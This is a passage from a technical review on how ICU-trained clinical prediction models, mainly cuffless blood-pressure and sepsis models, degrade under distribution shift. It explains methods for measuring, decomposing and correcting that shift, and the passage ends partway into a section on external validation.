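Moulaeifard and colleagues plotted the systolic error of their VitalDB-trained network against earth mover's distance (EMD) for the four external datasets and the MIMIC half of PulseDB. Error tended to rise with distance, and they suggest that mismatched blood pressures may be a dominant part of the difference between datasets. They report no correlation coefficient. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* gives the distances for the four external datasets. The last column of the table shows the approximate error of a device that always displays the VitalDB average of 116 mmHg, assuming normally distributed pressures.

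| Test set | EMD from VitalDB (mmHg) | Network's MAE (mmHg) | MAE of always showing 116 (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 18.8 | 18.45 | 23 |
| UCI | 16.0 | 25.05 | 22 |
| PPG-BP | 12.5 | 18.69 | 19 |
| BCG | 6.0 | 10.05 | 13 |

(The UCI figure in the last column again uses the SD of 21.4 mmHg from Weber-Boisvert and colleagues.)

The correlation between distance and the network's error is 0.78, but with only four datasets, its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to almost 1. Without BCG, the only dataset of mostly healthy people, the correlation falls to 0.03.

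EMD is calculated from blood pressures alone, without the waveforms. The device that always shows 116 mmHg doesn't use waveforms either, yet its errors have a correlation of 0.99 with EMD. Any model whose estimates stay near its training average will do worse on people whose pressures are far from that average. The correlation between the network's errors and EMD could therefore arise even if a given pulse waveform corresponded to the same pressure in every dataset.

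The pattern disappears for diastolic pressure, where the same network's errors on the four sets have a correlation of −0.11 with the diastolic distances. PPG-BP is the furthest from VitalDB (9.0 mmHg) and Sensors is the closest (2.4 mmHg), but the errors on them are almost the same, at 8.67 and 8.61 mmHg. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* also concludes that EMD alone does not determine the loss of accuracy, and names the make-up of the group and the length of the recordings as other likely factors.

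### What only labelled data can reveal

A model can fail even when the inputs and the outcomes both have the same distributions as before. In this invented example, everyone has a mean pressure of either 80 or 100 mmHg:

| Group | Share with a constricted-looking pulse | Pressure with that pulse | Pressure with any other pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU patients | 50% | 80 mmHg | 100 mmHg |
| Healthy people | 50% | 100 mmHg | 80 mmHg |

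A classifier trained to separate the two groups using only the pulses has an AUROC of 0.5. The EMD between their pressures is zero, because half of each group is at 80 mmHg and half at 100. But a model that learned the ICU relationship between pulse and pressure perfectly is wrong by 20 mmHg for every healthy person. Researchers can detect this error only by measuring pulse and pressure in the same healthy people. The change is less extreme in real data, but the curvature feature correlated positively with pressure in the UCI set and negatively in PPG-BP.

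A large measured shift can also be harmless. If a watch records a signal 100 times weaker than a finger clip does, a classifier can tell the two devices' signals apart perfectly, but a network that rescales every segment to the same height will not be affected by the difference. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?* that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its score.

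In a simulation in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, moving the mean of one input by 0.8 left the performance of most models largely unchanged. By contrast, the model in *An Exploratory Six-Probe Blood RNA Signature for Predicting 12-Month Cognitive Decline* did worse than a constant guess on 91 outside participants (R² = −0.222), even though each of its six inputs differed by less than 0.5 SD between the training data and those participants. These small differences don't rule out a change in how the six inputs combine, although the paper treats them as ruling out a shift in the inputs. A model that had overfitted its training data would also fail in this way without any shift.

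### Changes in error and calibration

With labelled target data, the most direct measurement is the model's error in the target group minus its error in the source group. For blood pressure, each error should be reported beside the error from predicting one constant value for everyone in that group. Errors in the reference measurements also affect the comparison. Suppose a model's errors have an SD of 10 mmHg in both groups, but the cuff used as the reference in the target group adds independent random errors with an SD of 8 mmHg. The measured SD in the target group becomes √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 mmHg, although the model is equally accurate in both groups.

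For risks, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of people in the bin) × |observed frequency − mean predicted risk|

A model that gives everyone at home a risk of 2.7% when 10% fall ill has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports much larger errors on data from a new source. Five models of chronic kidney disease had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out data from their own source. On a small sample from MIMIC-IV, their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 and every ECE exceeded 0.68. Since only 23.7% of that sample had the disease, the models must mostly have overestimated the risk, as one would expect after training on a group in which 62.5% had it. The paper calls this a stress test because the MIMIC-IV sample entirely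 lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs. The missing inputs may explain much of the drop in performance.

The apparent size of a drop in performance depends on the measure. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a network trained on X-rays from one US institution had an average AUROC across eight findings of 0.857 there and 0.824 on another hospital's images. With the alarm thresholds unchanged, its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008. The network still ranked the images well, but almost none of the oedema cases reached the threshold. On a third dataset, the average AUROC across ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which the study links to cleaner labels.

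*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* cites a sepsis competition in which the models' AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but their score on a metric that rewarded timely warnings was lower there than if they had made no predictions.

### Dividing a drop between its causes

To choose a remedy, a developer needs to know why a model's performance dropped as well as by how much. Reweighting the old data may help if the new population only has more of the kind of people on whom the model already performs poorly. If the same pulse corresponds to a different blood pressure in the new population, the developer probably needs new labels or new inputs.

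Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two by comparing people whose inputs are common in both populations. They reweight both groups until the inputs in each follow the same "shared" distribution:

shared distribution of x ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are how common the input x is in the source and in the target. The shared distribution is small wherever either population has few people. To match it, each source person gets a weight proportional to q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and each target person one proportional to p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). A source-versus-target classifier supplies these weights: with groups of equal size, they are its probabilities that a person belongs to the other group. An invented blood-pressure model shows the calculation:

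| People | MAE (mmHg) | Change (mmHg) | Meaning of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICU patients | 15 | | |
| ICU patients, weighted towards shared inputs | 12 | −3 | Shared inputs are easier |
| Healthy people, weighted towards shared inputs | 16 | +4 | Same inputs, different relationship to pressure |
| All healthy people | 18 | +2 | Inputs rare in the ICU are harder |

The three changes add up to the total rise of 3 mmHg. This total understates the effect of the changed relationship, which alone adds 4 mmHg, because the easier inputs partly offset it.

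For a move from the ICU to healthy people, the method's weak point is the overlap between the two groups. If a classifier can separate them almost perfectly, the shared distribution depends on a handful of unusual people, such as the fittest patients and the least fit volunteers. The final term then covers nearly everyone in the target group. Because the ICU has no comparable patients, the method cannot determine whether the model's errors on these people come from unfamiliar inputs or from a changed relationship. Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method on census records and satellite images, where the overlap may be greater.

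Zhang and colleagues divide a drop in performance more finely, among parts of the data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. They use Shapley values, which divide a total among factors that interact. Suppose that changing the age distribution alone raises the error by 2, changing the monitors alone raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 5. Age adds 2 if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 3. The monitors add 1 if they change first and 3 if they change second, so their share is 2.

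They tried this on a model that predicts death in the ICU, trained on data from eICU hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested on 250 patients from the South. Because the natural drop in performance between the regions was small, they first removed older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, then worsened by 0.0366 between the regions, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the drop by 36.6%. This shows that the method can find a known cause, but it is weaker evidence that age matters in real transfers.

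The method requires a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same drop in performance is attributed entirely to a change in the input if the input causes the outcome, and entirely to a change in the outcome if the outcome causes the input. Prediction errors cannot be used to determine which diagram is right. The method also assumes that every target patient has counterparts in the source data, but healthy people often have none in ICU data.

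Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, present a method that does not need a full diagram and adds confidence intervals. They applied it to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model's accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, with 3,750 records from each group. Comparing the means of each variable between the groups flagged nearly every variable as different. The decomposition attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to covariate shift, mostly in two diagnoses related to drugs and substance use. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

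In the team's other example, a model of public health-insurance coverage had a similar drop in accuracy, from 84% in one US state to 66% in another. The main cause there was a change in how the predictors, chiefly income, related to coverage. Drops of similar size can therefore need different remedies.

To find which inputs have changed their meaning, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model fixed and fit a correction to labelled target data:

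target prediction = source prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

For risks, the sum is on the log-odds scale. A penalty on the size of the coefficients δ pushes most of them to zero, so the inputs with non-zero coefficients are the candidates for concept shift. In COVID-19 patients, the method detected a weaker association between respiratory failure and hospitalisation after the Omicron variant than before it, which fits the medical literature. The method works with few target labels if only a few relationships have changed, but many change between a ventilated patient and a healthy smartwatch user. It also works only on tables of named variables, not on raw waveforms.

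Average performance can hide a large decline in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for such subgroups and explains the decline in each.

None of these methods identifies a physical cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Attempts to fix it don't work until investigators notice that the hospital uses different monitors. In this case, a decomposition would show a changed relationship between vital signs and sepsis, even though the disease is the same. A change in staff habits can be just as misleading. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* shows that when staff change only what they measure and when, the recorded data can display covariate shift and concept shift together.

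### Uncertainty estimates under shift

A model would be safer in a new population if it gave wider error margins to people it could not assess well. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* tests whether blood-pressure networks do this. The team trained XResNet1d50 on surgical patients from VitalDB, then tested it on other VitalDB patients and the four outside datasets.

Some networks gave only a pressure and learned by reducing the squared error. Others gave a pressure μ and a variance σ², and learned by reducing this loss:

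loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A small σ makes the second term large whenever the estimate is wrong, while a needlessly large σ raises the first term. The network therefore does best when σ matches its typical error on similar inputs.

The team captured doubt about the network itself in two ways. One was to train five networks from different random starting points (a deep ensemble) and measure how much they disagreed. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and repeats the estimate several times. For networks that predict a variance, the total is:

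total variance = average predicted σ² + variance of the repeated estimates

The team turned each estimate into an interval and calculated its Winkler score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true pressure lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true pressure to the nearest end of the interval. A 95% interval from 100 to 140 mmHg scores 40 if the true pressure is 130 mmHg, and 240 if it is 145 mmHg.

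Predicted uncertainty rose outside VitalDB, but by less than the error. For single networks that predicted a variance and did not use dropout, the typical uncertainty rose 15%, from 10.92 mmHg on new VitalDB patients to 12.58 mmHg on PPG-BP, while the MAE rose 51%, from 12.83 to 19.33 mmHg. If the errors were normally distributed, an interval of two uncertainties either side of the prediction would contain about 83% of the VitalDB pressures and 70% of the PPG-BP pressures, below the nominal 95%.

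Networks trained on squared error did far worse when dropout was their only source of uncertainty. With 4% dropout, their estimated uncertainty on VitalDB patients was about 1 mmHg, while their MAE was 12.53 mmHg. Dropout measures how much an estimate varies under small random changes to the network, so the uncertainty can be low even when the estimate is wrong.

Disagreement among the ensemble's five variance-predicting networks rose more sharply, from 3.96 mmHg on VitalDB to 10.69 mmHg on PPG-BP. A developer could measure this disagreement in healthy people without cuff readings. However, the rise may partly reflect recording length, since PPG-BP segments are much shorter than the training segments.

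Training the same network five times also showed how much chance affects an external test. For networks trained on squared error with 4% dropout, the interquartile range of the errors was 0.08 mmHg on VitalDB and 5.33 mmHg on PPG-BP. Networks that perform almost identically on data from the training source can differ widely on other data, so a drop in accuracy measured on one network partly depends on its random starting point.

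A single larger network had earlier achieved an error of 10.05 mmHg on BCG, whose participants are mostly healthy. Without dropout, the new squared-error networks had a median error of 13.83 mmHg on BCG, worse than the 12.2 mmHg of a constant guess. With dropout, the median error was 10.64 to 10.87 mmHg, better than the guess. The earlier result was therefore not due to chance alone, but it depends on training details that hardly affect the score on VitalDB.

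The team then recalibrated the uncertainties with data from 45 other VitalDB patients. Temperature scaling multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from predicted variance to observed squared error. Conformal prediction adjusts the intervals until they contain the intended share of the calibration patients' pressures. Recalibration helped the squared-error networks most. With 4% dropout, conformal prediction cut their 95% Winkler score on the UCI set from 825 to 174.

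The next table gives the best result of any method on each dataset, with the Winkler score averaged over 68% and 95% intervals. The last column is an estimate for a fixed interval based only on the mean and SD of pressures in that dataset, without the PPG.

| Test set | Best MAE (mmHg) | Best Winkler score | Winkler score of a fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 12.18 | 62.2 | About 73 |
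| BCG | 10.73 | 58.1 | About 59 |
| PPG-BP | 16.82 | 89.1 | About 80 |
| Sensors | 17.42 | 97.5 | About 85 |
| UCI | 18.79 | 106.4 | About 83 |

On three of the four outside sets, even the best method was less useful than the fixed interval. On the fourth, BCG, the two were about equal. The fixed interval has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the target group's true mean and SD, but a developer could get both from a survey of blood pressures.

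Conformal prediction guarantees that its intervals will contain the intended share of true values, but only if the calibration patients and the future users come from the same population. 45 surgical patients do not represent smartwatch owners. In the kidney-disease stress test of *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, conformal coverage was close to its target on the original data and fell to 21–25% on the MIMIC-IV sample.

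## Adapting an ICU-trained model to a new population

When an ICU-trained model works poorly on other people, its developers can correct its predictions, change its training or withhold doubtful predictions. The best choice depends on how the new population's data differ from the ICU data and on how many labelled cases (inputs paired with the correct answer) the developers have from the new population.

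| Remedy | What it needs | What it changes | Shift it can repair | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting intercept and slope | Target outcome rate, or some labelled target cases | Final predictions | Label shift, or predictions that are too extreme or too cautious | Some inputs have changed meaning and others have not |
| Reweighting | Source data, plus target frequencies of inputs or outcomes | Influence of each training case | Covariate or label shift | The source has no comparable people |
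| Fine-tuning | Labelled target cases | Last layers of the network | Concept shift, if earlier layers keep the useful information | Earlier layers discard that information |
| Full retraining | More labelled target cases | All weights | Any type | Labelled cases are scarce |
| Training across hospitals | Labelled data from several sources | Training set | Differences that the sources already cover | Every source is an ICU |
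| Personal calibration | The user's own reference readings | Estimates for that user | Stable differences between people | The user's body or sensor changes later |
| Abstaining | A score for poor or unfamiliar inputs | Which estimates the user receives | None, though it limits harm from covariate shift | Familiar inputs have changed meaning |

Most of the evidence on the first five remedies comes from moving models between hospitals, often from one ICU to another. This is easier than moving them to healthy people, because patients in both places are seriously ill and staff take similar measurements. A remedy that works between ICUs may therefore still fail for smartwatch users, while the reverse is unlikely.

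### Adjusting the intercept and slope

Recalibration leaves the model alone and passes its output through a simple formula. For risks, the formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), as in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality*:

new log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The intercept a moves every prediction up or down, and the slope b spreads predictions out or pulls them together. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model that needs a slope below 1 because it predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients whose true risk is 75%, and nearly 0% for patients whose true risk is 25%.

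Changing the intercept is enough to correct pure label shift. In the earlier example, patients with a certain pulse pattern had a 67% risk of shock (log-odds of 0.69) in an ICU where 20% of patients were in shock. If only one person in 1,000 is in shock, the intercept changes by −5.52, the difference between the log-odds of the two prevalences. The new log-odds are −4.83, a risk of 0.8%, which matches the result from Bayes' rule. This correction requires the new prevalence but no labelled cases.

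*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield et al., 2026) tested recalibration on patients from English general practices. The model, fitted to earlier patients, predicted five-year survival after a COPD diagnosis. Among patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2014, 79% survived, but the model predicted 76%. In London the figures were 81% and 75%. Adjusting the intercept almost closed both gaps. The AUROC stayed near 0.8, because recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking of patients.

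Recalibration also fails when the relationships between the inputs and the outcome change by different amounts. Suppose an ICU-trained model estimates blood pressure from the sum of two pulse features, x₁ + x₂, but in healthy people pressure depends on x₁ − x₂. If both features have the same variance in healthy people, the model's output is uncorrelated with their blood pressure. The best recalibration slope is then zero, which gives everyone the same estimate. In such cases, developers may have to re-estimate the effect of each input, according to the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

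Even a change in the outcome rate can be hard to correct if the rate varies between hospitals. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* tested a model of infection in children with cancer. After researchers adjusted the slope for each study, the model still predicted 44% more infections than occurred, although the 95% interval ran from 17% too few to 105% too many. The researchers estimated one intercept from all the studies combined, so it could not match the infection rate in each.

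### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting trains the model again on the same source patients, but gives more influence to those who are common in the target population:

weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

wᵢ = target frequency of cases like i / source frequency of cases like i

Weighting training examples by input frequency addresses covariate shift, and weighting them by outcome frequency addresses label shift. Neither method corrects concept shift, because each training waveform keeps its old label.

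Moulaeifard and colleagues based their weights on blood pressure. They sorted the pressures in each dataset into bins and divided the target share of each bin by the source share. This required the distribution of pressures in the target dataset, but no PPG recordings from it. They also set a minimum weight of 1, so that no training case lost its influence entirely. The next table applies their rule to the invented groups from the section on measuring shift:

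| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ICU share | Healthy share | Ratio | Weight used | ICU share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 1 | 25% |
| 120 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 140 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 160 | 10% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 8% |

With the minimum weight, the training data shift only partly towards the healthy group. The team reports that changing the minimum had little effect on its validation scores.

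On the four outside datasets, reweighting reduced the error by an average of 2.66 mmHg for systolic pressure and 0.86 mmHg for diastolic. However, only about 55% of the 72 comparisons improved. Splitting the systolic results by training data explains the difference:

| Training data | Average change in systolic MAE (mmHg) | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | −10.3 | 10 of 12 |
| VitalDB | −1.3 | 6 of 12 |
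| Both | +3.7 | 5 of 12 |

The average gain comes almost entirely from the MIMIC-trained networks, which started with the largest errors. Even after reweighting, only two of their 12 systolic results were more accurate than guessing the same value for everyone. Both were on BCG, the mostly healthy group.

Reweighting lowered the systolic error on BCG from 17.14 to 9.75 mmHg for the MIMIC-trained network developed with separate training and test patients. This is well below the 12.2 mmHg error from always predicting the same value. On the clinic patients of PPG-BP, reweighting raised the error for the same source and design from 35.66 to 45.75 mmHg. It lowered the error on BCG for eight of the nine training subsets, but raised the error on PPG-BP for seven.

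The BCG result is encouraging for healthy people, but chance may explain part of it because there were only 40 participants and the networks' results vary with their random initialisation.

Reweighting also becomes imprecise when the source has few comparable people. Kolawole and colleagues had 40 patients aged 18 to 25 among 2,315. If half the target users were in that age group, each of the 40 would need a weight of 28.9, and everyone else a weight of 0.51. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

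effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ 157

The weighted data are therefore about as informative as data from 157 equally weighted patients. Those 40 young people were all in intensive care. Elayan and colleagues had only 235 target patients in north-east England, and their reweighted model had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.786 for the original model.

Reweighting cannot help if the source data include no comparable people. Kolawole and colleagues' data, for example, include no athletes with slow heart rates. This group's source frequency is therefore zero, so calculating its weight would require division by zero, and there is no training case to weight. Moulaeifard and colleagues set the weight to 1 when a source bin is empty, which avoids the division but adds no patients.

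A related method gives rare, dangerous periods more influence during training. In *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation*, Tae, Park and colleagues (2026) balanced stable and unstable periods when training networks on PulseDB. Pulse-PPG's systolic error fell from 17.84 to 16.41 mmHg in periods with very high or low pressure, but its overall error rose from 13.72 to 14.00 mmHg.

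### Fine-tuning and full retraining

Developers can use labelled cases from the target population to change what the network has learned. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" to mean updating only the last layers, and "retraining" to mean updating all the layers, starting from the source model's weights. Other researchers often call both methods fine-tuning. The linear probes used to test wearable pre-training resemble updating only the last layers, since they also leave the network's features unchanged.

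One team used 216,536 ICU stays from HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict sepsis six hours ahead. Even between ICUs, 16 to 18 of 48 measurements differed by at least half a standard deviation between the Swiss database, HiRID, and each American one. Some differences may have been purely technical. For example, one type of white blood cell ranged up to 100% in one database but only 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories reported it differently. Developers should correct technical differences like this before they adapt a model.

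The next table compares unchanged source models with new models trained on 5% to 100% of the target hospital's training data. The values are AUROCs for a convolutional network:

| Source → target | Source model, unchanged | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
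| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.750 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.702 |

For HiRID, 5% of the data means about 1,200 stays, 76 of them with sepsis. A new model trained on so few cases did much worse than either source model. With 10%, or about 2,400 stays, it roughly matched a model trained on more than 51,000 stays in Boston. (Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here, because the HiRID test set has only 170 stays with sepsis.)

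Starting from the source model usually worked better than using it unchanged or training a new one. With up to 8,000 target stays, retraining all its weights ranked first on average, followed by training on source and target data together. Fine-tuning only the last layers did consistently worse, probably because the frozen layers had discarded information that mattered at the new hospital.

With 8,000 to 32,000 target stays, domain adaptation ranked first. This method trains on labelled data from both hospitals and adds a penalty if the network's internal features differ between them:

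total loss = source loss + target loss + λ × difference between source and target features

The penalty could cause problems outside the ICU. If 20% of ICU patients but only 1% of smartwatch users have atrial fibrillation, matching the two sets of features would make some healthy users resemble patients with the condition. The target loss counteracts this only if there are enough labelled users. A transformation learned from unlabelled data can also help, as it did for the infection model adapted to wearables, at least when a change of sensor is part of the problem.

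A Dutch study shows how much a new local model can improve on an imported one, even when the two hospitals are similar. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (De Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial model from Amsterdam on patients in Leiden. The model uses boosted decision trees to estimate the risk that a patient will return to the ICU or die within seven days of leaving it. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam but 0.72 in Leiden, although both are university hospitals with patients of similar age.

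The team retrained the model on Leiden data by building a new one with the same method, without starting from the Amsterdam model, and the AUROC rose to 0.79. A version trained only on admissions from 2011 to 2015 did equally well on patients from 2018 and 2019. However, the team also added inputs about disease severity and medical specialty, so local data may not explain the whole gain.

The retrained model was also more useful than a recalibrated version of the original. At a risk threshold of 5%, its net benefit (true alarms minus a penalty for false ones) was 0.035, compared with about 0.03 for the recalibrated model. The difference is equivalent to about five more true alarms per 1,000 patients, with no more false ones.

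Leiden had 10,052 admissions with 577 readmissions or deaths, all recorded during normal care. For a condition that affects 1% of healthy people, a study would need about 57,700 participants to find as many cases. In the sepsis study, a "small" target dataset could include around 400 cases, while Conroy and colleagues' wearable model had 128 people with COVID-19. Developers of wearable devices will therefore often have too few cases for full retraining to work well. Elayan and colleagues fitted a new model to their 235 patients alone. It had an AUROC of 0.727 and a calibration slope of 0.29, so its predictions were far too extreme.

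### Training across many hospitals

Training on data from several hospitals exposes a network to a wider range of patients, equipment and staff habits, so cues that work in only one place become less useful to it. This approach doesn't require data from the target population. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, using networks that predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Their data covered 334,812 stays from HiRID, eICU, MIMIC-IV and the Dutch database AUMCdb.

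Networks trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when tested on another. Networks trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best network trained on just one of those three. This is useful because developers cannot know in advance which source will suit a new hospital best. But networks trained on the hospital's own data still tended to do better. For sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was about 0.82 with local training and 0.79 with training on the other three databases. For kidney injury in HiRID, the figures were 0.83 and 0.68. The networks trained on three databases also often overestimated risk, so they would need recalibration.

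A model that performs as well at a new hospital as it did at the original one can still be worth adapting. The sepsis network trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV patients, but a network trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 on MIMIC-IV patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there is enough data.

The team also tried five training methods that favour relationships shared by all the source hospitals. None helped consistently. VREx, for example, raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

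Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that training on more hospitals helps because at least one is then more likely to resemble the next hospital where the model is used. This reasoning doesn't extend to healthy people in daily life, because adding ICUs adds no data from them. More varied hospital data doesn't always help either, and it didn't for the blood-pressure networks trained on both MIMIC and VitalDB.

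### What personal calibration adds

For blood pressure, developers can adapt a model to each user instead of to a whole population. Adding a fixed correction, as in the earlier smartwatch example, gives:

estimate now = cuff reading + (model output now − model output at calibration)

Personal calibration cancels any constant error for a user, so it can correct the part of concept shift that comes from stable differences between people. Some systems also give the network the calibration recording as an extra input or adjust its weights. Potail and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning for each patient reduced the error by up to 64%, but caution that such a figure means little without the number of cuff readings required.

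Much of the improvement comes from the cuff reading itself. Suppose people's usual systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, and each person's pressure varies around their usual value with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, methods that use no sensor would have these errors:

| Displayed value | SD of error (mmHg) | MAE (mmHg) |
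|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole group | √(18² + 8²) = 19.7 | 15.7 |
| The user's last cuff reading | √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 | 9.0 |
| The user's long-term average | 8 | 6.4 |

A device with a broken sensor could reduce its error from 15.7 to 9.0 mmHg by repeating the last cuff reading. A calibrated device should be more accurate than that repeated reading, because otherwise its sensor adds nothing. Mehta and colleagues' calibrated network failed a similar test against early reference readings in MIMIC.

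The benefit of the sensor depends on how well it tracks changes within a person. If its estimates have a correlation of r with that person's blood pressure, the standard deviation of the error is at least √(1 − r²) times what it would be if the device always showed the person's average. For the chest belt tested by Heimark and colleagues, r was only 0.23 within ICU patients, so the sensor could reduce the standard deviation by at most 3%.

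### How calibration drifts

Personal calibration becomes less accurate after a change in something the cuff reading corrected for. Potail and colleagues list new medication, disease, ageing, stress, temperature, posture and strap tightness among the causes. The device keeps showing plausible numbers, so the user may not notice.

Calibration can drift within minutes or over weeks. Potail and colleagues describe an optical bracelet that met the accuracy limits of a cuff standard when users sat with the wrist at heart height. The standard deviation of its errors rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and 12.5 mmHg when they stood. In *Blood Pressure Measurement Based on the Camera and Inertial Measurement Unit*, 15 people used a smartphone method with a single calibration for a month, and the spread of their systolic errors tended to grow. According to *Advances in principles and technologies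 of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring*, Samsung requires users to recalibrate its blood-pressure app every 28 days.

More frequent calibration reduces drift but makes the device more dependent on the cuff. Tae and colleagues measured this with two calibrated models on PulseDB. PPG2BP-Net takes the calibration data as an input, while test-time calibration (TTC) adjusts the network's weights. Both started with a reference reading every two hours, and the team then added readings at other times:

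| Calibration schedule | Readings per recording | PPG2BP-Net, systolic MAE (mmHg) | TTC, systolic MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 3.3 | 9.33 | 11.28 |
| Plus random times | 9.9 | 7.44 | 9.27 |
| Plus changes in arterial-line pressure | 9.8 | 5.84 | 8.97 |
| Plus changes detected from the PPG | 8.8 | 7.27 | 9.24 |

Taking extra readings at random times gave over half the improvement that came from calibrating when arterial pressure changed. Timing still mattered, especially for PPG2BP-Net, but a home device has no arterial line to detect those changes. With TTC, using the PPG-based detector to time the readings reduced the error by only 0.28 mmHg more than taking the same number at random times.

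The main results do not include a baseline that simply repeats the latest reference reading. That baseline would also improve with a new reading after every large change in pressure, so the lower errors do not prove that the PPG contributed much. It is also unclear how well the detector would work in healthy people. In VitalDB, 85.4% of the unstable segments came from patients on vasopressors, while pressure in healthy people changes mostly with activity, posture and sleep.

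A fair test would give the same cuff readings to the device and to a baseline that simply repeats them, then compare both with new readings hours, days and weeks later. It should also include changes in blood pressure. Heimark and colleagues say that a calibrated device should not only pass the standard for cuffs but also be tested for stability over time and accuracy while pressure changes. Studies do not yet follow a common method. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* reviewed 33 studies of cuffless devices and found that some calibrated with a cuff, others used details such as age and weight, and some did not describe their method.

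### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The software can also withhold an estimate when the signal is poor or unlike the model's training data. It calculates a score for signal quality, unfamiliarity or uncertainty and gives no estimate if the score crosses a threshold. This does not correct any type of shift, because the model is unchanged, but it can prevent some of the errors that covariate shift would cause.

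Rejecting poor-quality signals leaves gaps in the data, often at the times when a wearable device would be most useful. *From Biosignals to Bedside* warns that strict quality checks may improve accuracy but leave fewer estimates during activity. Ding and colleagues' atrial fibrillation detector worked well on good signals in the Stanford recordings, but these made up only a fifth of the signals. Researchers therefore need to report the share of recordings they reject as well as the accuracy on the rest.

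Rejecting people who differ from the training population is harder to justify than rejecting noise. If a classifier can separate ICU patients from healthy smartwatch users almost perfectly, a strict threshold would reject nearly all the healthy users, while a looser one would let through some whose estimates are wrong. The model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to these errors, since blood-pressure networks became less certain on outside data, but not by enough to match their larger errors.

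Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs also doesn't prevent errors on inputs that resemble the training data. In the earlier example, the same pulses implied opposite pressures in ICU patients and healthy people, so the software would accept every pulse from a healthy person and estimate the pressure incorrectly.

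## What external validation can and cannot establish

After training or adapting a model, developers usually test it on people from another source. If it does well, they may call it "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers can mistake this label for a sign of approval for clinical use. What a good result justifies depends on who took part in the test and what the researchers measured.

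### Three claims and the studies that support them

Reproducibility means a model works in new people from the same population as its training data. Transportability means it works in a different population, such as healthy people instead of ICU patients. Clinical benefit means people fare better with the model than without it.

| Claim | Study that can support it | Example for an ICU-trained rhythm detector |
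|---|---|---|
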